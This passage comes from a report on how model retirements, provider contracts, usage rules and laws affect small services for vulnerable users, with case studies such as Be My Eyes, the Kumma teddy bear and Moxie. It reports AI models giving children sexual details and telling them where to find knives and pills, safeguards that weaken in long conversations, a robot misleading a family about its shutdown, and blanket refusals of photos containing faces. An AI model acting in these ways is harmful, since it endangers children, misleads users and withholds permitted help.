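- If the model fails and staff rewrite the instructions, they need new conversations, because they have fitted the instructions to the old ones. A second round of both sets brings the total to £40,000.

That is the assumed cost for the invented service if it stays with its provider. An unfamiliar model from another company might need a third round, which would bring the total to the £60,000 assumed for leaving. Double reading adds a small cost for settling disagreements. Stamatis and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on 97% of conversations, and a third psychologist decided the rest.

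According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), forced changes come roughly every 12 months. At that rate, revalidation would cost the support service £40,000 a year, or another 33 pence per conversation. A service ten times as large could run the same tests for about 3 pence per conversation.

Time may be harder to find than money. Two rounds take 800 hours. A full-time clinician works about 300 hours in Anthropic's 60-day notice period, so the service would need nearly three clinicians working on nothing else. With OpenAI's six months' notice, the work would take about one full-time post, shared between at least two people.

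An AI judge could reduce the reading. Stamatis and colleagues used one that flagged all six crises in their random sample and wrongly flagged only 5 of the other 594 conversations. But in an earlier batch of 10,000 conversations, a more sensitive setting had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so the researchers raised the threshold.

A judge is most useful for comparing an old model with a new one. Kaplan points out that its biases largely cancel out if they are the same for both models, though it can still miss a change in its blind spots. Staff could run both models on the same conversations and read only those where the scores differ. This requires the old model to still be running, and many developers wait too long. Among the open-source applications in *When the Model Retires* (2026), four in five replacements of a retired model happened after it had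 stopped working.

Services could also share tests. *K-Bench* (2026) provides a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, with scoring calibrated against clinicians' judgements. Services could use its results to rule out unsuitable models cheaply, but each would still have to test its own instructions, filters and alerts.

### When a forced upgrade protects users

There is a strong case for retiring old models. Three of the comparisons found that OpenAI's newer models handled crises better than the GPT-4o family, and GPT-4o overlooked a 17-year-old's crisis in two runs out of five. A service short of money has good reason to put off testing a replacement, and it might stay on GPT-4o forever if its provider allowed it. Retiring the old model would most benefit the users of a careless service that had never tested that model either.

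A change of model may help a careful service less than it helps others, and may harm it more. Better crisis detection in the underlying model adds little if the service has its own risk monitor, as Alongside did in 2024. If such a service had chosen GPT-4o for its caution about advice, moving to GPT-5-mini could take away that caution.

The new model might also handle a crisis in a way that suits most apps but not a counselling service. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a 2025 study of six models, few of which consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Another study found that a model became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of suicide risk. A quick referral may be reasonable in a homework app, but a support service may need a teenager to keep writing until a counsellor can take over.

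The evidence therefore favours moving services off the GPT-4o generation, but it doesn't support a general rule that newer models are safer. A service that moved automatically from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could have exposed its users to more harmful replies. Providers could reduce this risk by keeping the old model available for at least six months after its replacement goes on sale. Careful services could then compare the two models before switching, and the old model's shutdown would still force the rest to move.

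## What contracts, usage rules and laws require

Whether a service gets time to test a new model depends partly on its contract. A small customer normally clicks to accept the provider's standard terms, which include rules about health advice and children. Laws impose further duties, mostly on the service.

### Standard terms compared

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). The table compares Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's previous agreement, from May 2025, so some details of OpenAI's terms may have changed.

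| | Anthropic (June 2025) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a breach | Any time, with 30 days' notice | No general right to do so during the agreed term |
| Grounds for suspending access | Suspected breach, legal bar, security risk, much higher costs, loss of a supplier | Breach, legal requirement, "Security Emergency" |
| Warning before suspension | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, or none if urgent |
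| New list prices | Take effect within 30 days of posting | Take effect 14 days after posting |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but it can end a customer's whole contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It can also suspend access if one of its suppliers cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, so a dispute between the two companies could stop a British helpline that uses Anthropic's models, even if no one had breached the helpline's contract.

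OpenAI's definition of a security emergency included any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. Read literally, that might include the normal operation of a crisis service. But OpenAI could suspend access for this reason only if doing so was necessary to deal with the emergency, and it promised to try to keep the suspension narrow.

Larger customers could get better protection. Under the May 2025 agreement, most changes to OpenAI's policies did not affect order forms already signed by both sides. A hospital group with a signed order could keep the old rules until renewal, while a charity that had bought access through the website had to accept the new rules or stop using the service.

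Neither standard contract guarantees a level of uptime. Anthropic supplies its models "as available" and does not guarantee uninterrupted use. Providers offer uptime guarantees separately. In 2025, OpenAI promised 99.9% uptime to businesses that bought capacity in advance, and Google's cloud business gave customers credits when Gemini missed its uptime target. If a credit were worth 10% of a month's charges, the invented support service would get £333 off a later bill.

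### Who pays when something goes wrong

Anthropic's liability to the support service would be limited to £40,000, the service's yearly bill. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same 12-month limit in OpenAI's current terms. If Anthropic broke the contract and the service had to spend £60,000 moving to another model, the service might recover much less than £40,000, because Anthropic's terms exclude the cost of buying a substitute. Anthropic would owe nothing if it had suspended the account under its suspension clause.

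The service's own liability can be larger. Customers must defend Anthropic against outside claims that arise from breaches of its usage policy, and the 12-month limit does not apply. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers had to defend OpenAI against any outside claim related to their application. If a family had sued OpenAI over a reply in the charity's app, the charity could have had to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, even if nobody at the charity could have predicted it.

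In return, both companies defend customers against claims that the model infringed copyright or other intellectual property. Neither promises to defend them against claims that a reply injured a user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) remove the protection for the model's output if a customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

### Rules on health advice

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Under the policy, before an individual receives advice on diagnosis or treatment, including for mental health conditions, a qualified person with the authority to change the advice must review it. The individual must also be able to see that AI helped to produce it. General information and wellness content, such as education about sleep or stress, need no review.

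One conversation can involve both kinds of content. The support service's model may explain why a regular routine helps people sleep. But a qualified person has to approve the reply before the model tells a teenager that three sleepless nights and a feeling of hopelessness suggest depression, and recommends a treatment. If one conversation in ten needed a review, and each review took five minutes of a clinician's time at £50 an hour, the reviews would cost £50,000 a year, which is more than the model costs. The teenager would also have to wait. The service would probably instruct the model to avoid such judgements and offer a counsellor instead.

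OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are less specific than Anthropic's. A customer may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This might allow a clinician to approve a set of recommendations in advance, which would suit SARHAchat, the contraceptive assistant that uses GPT-4. Under Anthropic's rule, a qualified person would probably have to review each recommendation. OpenAI's looser wording also makes it harder for a service to know whether it is complying. OpenAI separately states that it does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment, and makes customers responsible for following medical law.

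### Rules on children

Google had the strictest rule on children. In 2025, its terms for the Gemini API barred developers from using the API in apps aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. A support service for teenagers therefore could not have used it, however well Gemini did in tests. The terms also barred using the API to give medical advice.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed minors to use its services only with a parent's or guardian's consent. A homework app can ask for that consent when a child signs up, but a teenager who wants to talk about abuse at home may not be able to ask a parent or guardian for it.

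OpenAI's current policies forbid exposing minors to graphic self-harm content. They also forbid inferring people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school app that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts would rely on that exception, but one that scores pupils' moods for their teachers might break the rule.

Both companies expect developers to add their own safeguards. Anthropic suggests measures such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and says organisations that serve minors are "best situated" to understand how their users behave. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* makes developers responsible for preventing child sexual abuse on their own products, while Anthropic monitors API traffic and acts against violations.

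OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces six optional policies that developers can use to filter content on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. None is specifically about suicide, so a counselling service would still have to write its own policy on the subject where it needs one most. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal safeguards go further than these policies.

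### Which choices belong to the service

| Safety choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Tone, reading level, extra filters, when to offer a counsellor | The service |
| Which safeguards to add for children | The service, though Anthropic requires it to add some |
| Whether to tell users that they are talking to AI | Anthropic requires it, and the service chooses the wording |
| Whether a professional reviews individual health advice | Anthropic requires review, and OpenAI requires "appropriate involvement" where the advice needs a licence |
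| What the provider's filters block | The provider |
| When a model version disappears | The provider |

A service can ask for an exception. OpenAI grants them case by case, after considering the customer, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, but it lists no such programme for crisis counselling.

OpenAI also limits how a service can prepare to stop using its models. Customers may not use them to write, score or select training material for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. OpenAI allows evaluation, so the support service could use an OpenAI model to judge a rival model's replies in a test, but it could not then use those scores to train the rival model.

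### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI products used in the EU, so it could affect the British support service if it had users in Ireland. Companies that make general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

These companies must document how they trained and tested a model. They must also give businesses that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do, including the tasks it suits, the rules for using it and how to connect it to other software. They must keep this information up to date. But the Act sets no minimum notice period for retiring a model.

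*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that this information is generic. A developer must report known biases in its training data but does not have to predict how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. Similarly, a provider could meet its duty without telling the support service how often the model misses British teenagers' slang for self-harm.

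The Act is much stricter about "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and systems that decide who gets public benefits or a place at school. Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, have competent people oversee it, monitor it and keep logs. They must also suspend it if they have reason to think it may be dangerous. In a crisis service, suspending the model would itself be dangerous unless counsellors could take over the six or seven crisis conversations expected that day.

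Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and technical access they will give the system's maker. This is the closest the Act comes to giving a downstream service a right to inspect the model. But a chatbot that offers only emotional support would probably not count as high-risk. It would mainly have to tell users that they are talking to AI, and avoid exploiting their age or disability in harmful ways.

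The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### American state laws

American states mostly regulate the company that offers a chatbot to the public. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must publish and follow a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required similar crisis procedures and reminders since November 2025.

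These laws bind OpenAI when it operates its own companion chatbot, but when another company builds one on OpenAI's model, that company is normally the operator. A new model version that stopped giving crisis referrals could therefore put a service in breach even if the service had changed nothing. A service can reduce this risk by using fixed rules outside the model to make referrals, as Alongside did in 2024.

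In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Licensed therapists may use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A service could not get around this law by switching to a model provider with looser rules.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires companies to disclose that the chatbots are AI. It also offers a legal defence to companies that take certain precautions, which include recording the foundation models they used. A company would struggle to keep that record accurate if its provider changed which model an undated name refers to.

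### Medical devices that change

Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. In the United States, the maker may then need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A later change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness may require a new application.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and how it will handle the risks. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

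Such a plan could allow a therapy app to move to a newer dated version of its model if the new version caught every crisis in 300 staged conversations. Like any check done before an update, this test would not work if the provider changed the model without changing its name. A plan to adopt whatever model the provider releases next might also be too vague for the FDA to approve.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025, using a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with depression as an example. The FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health. The committee only gives advice, so the meeting created no new rules. A company building such a device on an OpenAI model would also have to account for OpenAI's statement that it does not intend its services for treatment.

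### Exit plans in finance

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to have an exit plan for suppliers of technology that supports their critical or important functions. Their contracts with these suppliers must include notice periods and give the firms time to move to another supplier.

Regulators can also supervise suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Reed and colleagues think DORA only partly solves the problem of many firms depending on a few cloud and model providers. They expected Britain to designate major AI providers under a similar system by the end of 2026.

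Health services have weaker duties than financial firms. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires medium-sized and large healthcare providers to plan for disruption and manage security risks from suppliers. But it does not contain DORA's detailed rules on exit plans and generally does not cover social services or small charities. A bank in Dublin may need a plan for replacing the model that answers questions about mortgages, while a helpline using the same model may not need one.

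If the exit-plan duty were extended to helplines and the support service had to keep a second model fully tested, the first round of tests alone would cost it £60,000. A plan to hand conversations to counsellors would be cheaper, provided enough of them were available. A duty on services alone would put the cost on the party with the least money and bargaining power. Supervising the providers would help small services more. Those services might benefit even if the regulator acted only to protect banks, because banks and small services may use the same models and data centres.

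### Who should be responsible

Anthropic's contract makes customers responsible for deciding whether the model's answers are suitable for their users. The main complaint about such terms is that they make a service responsible for a model it cannot inspect. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge is split along the supply chain. The developer knows about the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it. Customers know the setting but may never hear about those weaknesses, because suppliers keep them confidential or have not noticed them. Other faults appear only when a customer combines the model with its own software.

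Providers argue that only the service knows its users, and for some risks this is a strong argument. A support service knows how old its users are, which words they use for self-harm and whether a counsellor is on duty at midnight. OpenAI cannot know these things for every service that uses its models. If providers were responsible for every reply in every app, they might refuse to supply crisis services.

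But knowing its users does not help a service predict what a new model version will do. Providers also apply this argument inconsistently. They defer to the service's knowledge when they assign responsibility for safeguards, yet set their own filters without asking what a counselling service needs. A reasonable explanation is that providers cannot trust every customer to be careful, as OpenAI's suspension of a toymaker showed. A service with good clinical evidence should still have a realistic way to get an exception.

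Regulators have not accepted ignorance as a defence. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument and held the authority responsible for using the system. People who use a small charity's services need the same protection, even though the charity has far less power than a tax authority.

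Strict responsibility can discourage a service from looking for problems, though. Reed and colleagues warn that an organisation that monitors carefully produces evidence a regulator can use against it. If the support service read 600 conversations and found three serious mistakes, it would have a record of its own failures, while a service that read none could say it had not known of any.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm in an AI supply chain: stopping it, correcting its cause, compensating the people affected and preventing it. The support service can stop a harm by switching off the model, and it can prevent some harms with its own filters and tests, but it can't correct a fault inside the provider's model. It might have to compensate a user, and its contract limits how much it could recover from the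 provider.

Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution to a risk, its knowledge and control, and its ability to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI would remain primarily responsible. Their proposal mainly concerns autonomous AI in finance, online platforms and data protection, but the same division would suit a support service. The service would be responsible for its instructions, tests and staffing, while the model provider would have to tell customers about known weaknesses and give them time to test changes. The research received funding from Microsoft, which sells AI models, but the proposal would increase suppliers' duties.

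Such a duty would matter most when a new version is worse than the old one, as Stamatis and colleagues found with GPT-5.1's replies about self-harm. If OpenAI had seen the same decline in its own tests and had been required to tell its customers, a careful service could have stayed on GPT-5.

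## Case reports from services for blind people, children and people in distress

Standard contracts allow a provider to restrict a service or cut it off, and OpenAI has done both to products for vulnerable users. In 2023, its privacy measures kept blind people from getting descriptions of faces, and in 2025 it suspended the maker of a talking teddy bear. Other services for children and people in distress have closed because they ran out of money, because regulation cost too much or because their founders judged them unsafe.

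### Be My Eyes and the missing faces

Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers who describe what a phone's camera shows. In March 2023, the company began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, a feature in which GPT-4 describes a photo and answers questions about it. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people tested it until early August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures. By September it had 16,000 testers, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

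The testers found mistakes. One recalled that the feature had very confidently listed a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the feature for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and let them switch from the AI to a volunteer.

Testers also wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people on social media and themselves. OpenAI was wary of allowing this because of privacy laws and because the model's descriptions might be biased. It had trained the model to refuse most questions about traits such as race and to refuse to name people in photos. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused to name people more than 98% of the time. During the trial, OpenAI's system also blurred some faces or left them out of descriptions.

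The problem got worse in mid-September. According to Redmond, a user who wrote about the app for the charity Vision Ireland, it began to reject any picture that contained a face. In Redmond's example, a photo of a young man beside a lake, the block meant that a blind user couldn't get a description of the lake or the mountains either. Many users were angry, and some blamed Be My Eyes.

It is unclear which company caused the outright refusals. Be My Eyes attributed the blurring to OpenAI's engine in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, a statement dated 18 September 2023, but also warned that its own search for a solution might temporarily break the app or make it refuse some pictures.

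Be My Eyes sided with its users in the statement. It said they were asking for basic descriptions of faces, which is different from identifying people. It added that blind people struggled to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos without these descriptions. It promised to work with OpenAI, blindness organisations and regulators, but warned that full face descriptions might not be possible in the short term.

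The next morning, Be My Eyes published a change to its privacy policy, and soon afterwards the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked about this, the chief executive said only that the feature was currently working. A week after the statement, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe people's faces without naming them. It hoped eventually to let blind users identify people too, if it could deal with the concerns about privacy and bias.

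Be My Eyes got what it had asked for, with description allowed and naming still forbidden. The solution may also have involved how the app handled users' photos, but this is a guess based on the timing of the new privacy policy.

Be My Eyes was a small partner, but it had advantages that the invented support service would lack. OpenAI was about to make picture input widely available, and Be My Eyes gave it thousands of testers and a sympathetic example of what the technology could do. Those testers requested about 750,000 descriptions a month, compared with the support service's 10,000 conversations. OpenAI could also agree to the request without giving up its rule against naming people. If talks had failed, Be My Eyes would still have had its volunteers, and in Grossman and Hart's bargaining formula, a party with more to fall back on gets more from the deal.

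Publicity may have mattered more than any of these, since the descriptions returned within a day of the statement. But the two companies could already have been close to a fix. A counselling charity that wanted a looser filter on talk of self-harm would find it harder to argue its case in public, because many people would see the filter as protection.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason for its restriction. The people in a blind user's photos have not agreed to let an AI company analyse their faces, and Redmond recalls that the app once named someone without being asked. Redmond compares the conflict to a taxi driver who objects to a guide dog, where society decided long ago that the blind passenger's right comes first. There is no such agreement yet on whether a blind person's right to a description outweighs a stranger's wish not to have their face analysed, so the provider decides for every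 service that uses its model.

### Kumma's answers

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 it used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose other models on a website. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) at the American consumer group PIRG bought Kumma and three other AI toys. One could not stay connected to the internet, so they fully tested only Kumma, a robot called Miko 3 and a stuffed rocket called Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's model. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

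In short exchanges about sex, drugs and violence, all three toys tended to change the subject or suggest asking an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. In longer conversations, Kumma explained sexual practices in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches. GPT-4o produced all of these answers. When the researchers switched Kumma to a model from Mistral, a French company, the toy explained step by step how to light a match.

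Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way their researchers did, so the long conversations show what Kumma could say when pressed, not what children usually heard. The answers about matches and knives are more worrying because a small child could easily ask about them.

The results for the other two toys suggest that the toymaker's own safeguards made a large difference. Curio, which makes the rocket, lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information, so the rocket may also have used an OpenAI model. Yet it refused most questions about dangerous objects and would not discuss weapons even in a long conversation about Norse warriors. Miko 3 usually didn't retain the previous question, which made it less engaging but also prevented the long conversations in which Kumma did worst.

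OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. FoloToy could have dealt with this weakness by limiting how long Kumma remembered a conversation. In the terms of Laufer and colleagues' game, FoloToy looks like a free-rider.

Parents could not easily have compared the underlying models. Curio disclosed its suppliers only in its small print. Murray and colleagues checked Miko 3's box and product page but could not find which model it used. OpenAI told them that nobody under 13 may use its models. When they asked why toymakers could use those models in products for young children, OpenAI referred them to its usage policies, which make developers responsible for protecting minors.

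### What happened after the suspension

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*). FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its toys. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) dates the suspension a few days later, but Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* also dates it to the day after the report. OpenAI did not disclose the terms.

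FoloToy announced on Monday 24 November that it was selling Kumma again, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Journalists who checked which model the bear was using that week found three different answers:

- Gizmodo reported that FoloToy's website described its toys as "powered by GPT-4o", and concluded that OpenAI appeared to have lifted the suspension.
- Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of GPT-5.1 on the website where owners choose a model. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored access.
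- By Thursday 27 November, FoloToy's website said that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025).

OpenAI gave a clearer answer the following March, when it told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at that time.

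OpenAI probably never lifted the suspension, and FoloToy probably moved Kumma to Coze within about two weeks. The mention of GPT-4o was probably left over from older text. FoloToy's claim about GPT-5.1 is harder to explain. PIRG noted that it might be false. Landymore suggests that the company could have opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. FoloToy could also have used GPT-5.1 through another company's account, as xAI used Claude through Cursor, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

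PIRG tested Kumma again in December and found the bear "better behaved", a phrase FoloToy quotes in *Building AI Toys for Families*. Combs (2025) also reports that FoloToy changed the toy after its safety audit. The company says it tightened its rules on which subjects the toy can discuss and that owners cannot turn the new protections off. It had also changed the model, so the retest cannot show which change helped.

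FoloToy describes the pause in sales as "a choice" rather than a regulatory requirement. No regulator ordered the pause, but FoloToy does not mention that OpenAI had cut the company off within a day of PIRG's report. The company also says its toys do not rely on any single model provider by default. That design helps explain how it could resume sales after about ten days.

A second provider would likewise protect a careful service from a wrongful suspension, but FoloToy's case shows that being able to switch providers also makes a ban less effective against a careless company. OpenAI's ban had no effect on the instructions for lighting a match, because a Mistral model had produced them. Only FoloToy could apply the same safeguards to every model the bear could use.

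### PIRG's sign-up test

In early 2026, PIRG tested how much providers ask before they let a developer use their models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore's account of the March report. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether their product was for minors.

The testers then built a chatbot that behaved like a children's teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's extra questions did not stop PIRG from building the bear.

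Google bans the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys for sale online whose makers claimed to use Gemini. Such a rule affects honest developers most, because a toymaker that ignores it may face no check at sign-up.

OpenAI responded that it runs automatic checks to detect harm to minors and acts against developers who break its rules. PIRG's test does not contradict this, because the bear it built was a prototype that no child used, and a provider might detect problems once real conversations began. But FoloToy's bear, Kumma, was already on sale when OpenAI suspended the company, and PIRG had found the problem by buying a Kumma and talking to it.

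R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore that an AI company should at least keep a list of everyone who wants to make a product for children. The list would put almost no burden on a small service, and the provider would know whom to warn if a new version became less safe for teenagers. A stricter check, such as requiring test results before granting access, would catch more careless developers but could delay a small charity for months.

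### Shops and lawmakers intervene

PIRG tested seven more AI toys in 2026. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and explained where to look for dangerous objects in the home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, the same weakness PIRG had found in Kumma a year earlier. OpenAI had told Ars Technica in December 2025 that it was investigating Alilo and whether the company was using its API.

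A provider may not be able to tell which account a toy is using, and parents may not know who made the toy. In November 2026 the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message for people at risk of self-harm. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody could find out who made it. The reply may have been a general safety message that appeared at the wrong time. It could help an adult in danger, but a three-year-old would not understand it.

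After a letter from more than 150 organisations and experts, and tests by PIRG and NBC News, Amazon removed many AI toys from its website and announced that brands would need its approval to sell them. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents*, reports that Amazon had removed dozens of the toys that PIRG and NBC News identified.

The removals also affected toys with better safeguards. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon removed products from Miko and Curio along with those from GoLabs and Alilo. PIRG had found that Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when a child ended a conversation, and Miko says that PIRG's report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. Amazon may let such toys back once it has checked them, but Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that organised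 the letter, complained that it was unclear how approval would work.

State laws will soon restrict these toys further. California has banned the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban on certain toys for children aged 12 and younger starts on 22 February. A toymaker covered by these laws cannot avoid them by switching to another AI model, so its business in those states now depends more on lawmakers than on OpenAI.

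### Moxie and OpenMoxie

Moxie was a $799 robot for children aged five to ten, made by the American company Embodied. It had an animated face, played games, told jokes and talked with children about their lives. Some families bought it for autistic children. The conversations depended on a large language model that ran on remote computers, and Embodied paid for it.

Late in 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, said an important investor had failed to provide money at the last minute, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. Embodied could not pay for the remote computers its robots relied on, so the robots would lose their main function within days or weeks.

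Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye. When one owner asked her Moxie whether she should keep it on the shelf after the shutdown, it said yes, so that they could keep chatting. The reply was affectionate but didn't accurately describe what was about to happen. Operators that expect to close a service should write the explanation themselves rather than leave it to the model.

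Some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees, and others asked Embodied to release its software. In early 2025 the company released OpenMoxie, which lets a family run the robot's server on a computer at home. Owners had to install an update on the robot before Embodied shut down its own servers, which it promised to do by 30 January. They then had to set up OpenMoxie themselves. In a letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, the company said it could not provide customer support and directed them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video.

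OpenMoxie therefore kept the robot working only for families with enough time and technical skill to run a small AI service for their child. A parent who missed the letter in January could have been left with a robot that no longer talked. Embodied also gave no guarantee that the software would be secure, reliable or compliant with consumer protection rules.

Embodied described OpenMoxie as independent of the company's cloud but did not say in the letter whether the robot still needed a commercial model. For most families it probably did. Running the server at home replaces Embodied's part of the system, but Moxie's replies still have to come from a language model, and few families had a computer that could run a comparable one. A family that used a commercial API instead would become a direct customer of the provider and would have to deal with the next model retirement itself. At the 44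 cents a conversation assumed for the support service, one chat a day would cost about $160 a year.

Embodied had run out of money to pay any model provider, so a second one could not have saved Moxie. An agreement to release the software if the company failed, made when it sold the first robots, would have helped more. Families would have had longer to prepare, and Embodied could have tested the home version while it still had staff. In 2024, American consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to look into products that stop working without a company's servers, and proposed that companies guarantee a minimum period of support.

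### Woebot, Yara AI and Character.AI

Woebot, a mental health chatbot launched in 2017, closed its app on 30 June 2025. It had raised more than $100 million, and in 2021 the FDA gave its treatment for postnatal depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) describes Woebot's three-year partnership with Akron Children's, an Ohio healthcare system, which began in 2023. Clinicians in three rural communities recommended Woebot to patients aged 13 to 17 who showed signs of depression or anxiety. The app closed more than a year before the partnership was due to end.

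Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The company handled the ending better than many, announcing the date about two months in advance and letting users download their conversations until the last day. Two months would be enough time for a clinician, if one was available, to arrange something else for a teenager who relied on the app.

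Yara AI, a much smaller therapy app, closed in November 2025. Joe Braidwood started it with a clinical psychologist on less than $1 million, and they took advice from other mental health professionals. It had a few thousand users at most. The company used models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and avoided OpenAI's because of reports that ChatGPT flattered users, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025).

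Braidwood closed Yara mainly because he thought AI could be dangerous for someone in a crisis or with deep trauma, although he said nothing alarming had happened on the app. The team had tried to manage the risk by giving it two modes, one for emotional support and one for moving a user towards human help as quickly as possible. But people's mental states can change quickly, and Braidwood thought current models were bad at noticing small signs that build up over many conversations.

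Yara had also run out of money in July, and Braidwood was reluctant to ask an interested investor for money while he had these doubts. The Illinois ban on AI therapy then made fundraising harder because investors worried about liability. Braidwood decided to stop after OpenAI reported that more than a million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT.

Yara's reliance on other companies' models mattered even though no provider forced it to close. Braidwood doubted whether models trained on vast amounts of internet text were suitable for therapy at all, and he thought the problem was too big for a small company to solve. Having three suppliers did not help, because he had the same doubt about all their models. Yara could choose between models and add its own filters, but it could not influence how the providers trained the models.

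Character.AI, the companion app, had far more money and users but also faced lawsuits. In written testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Torney (2025) cited an October 2024 *New York Times* report on a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the order of events does not prove this.

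In early December, a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and that users' data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The exception protects teenagers' private conversations from a buyer they did not choose, but it also means they could lose companions that adults get to keep.

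### The cases by cause

| Case | What happened to users | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
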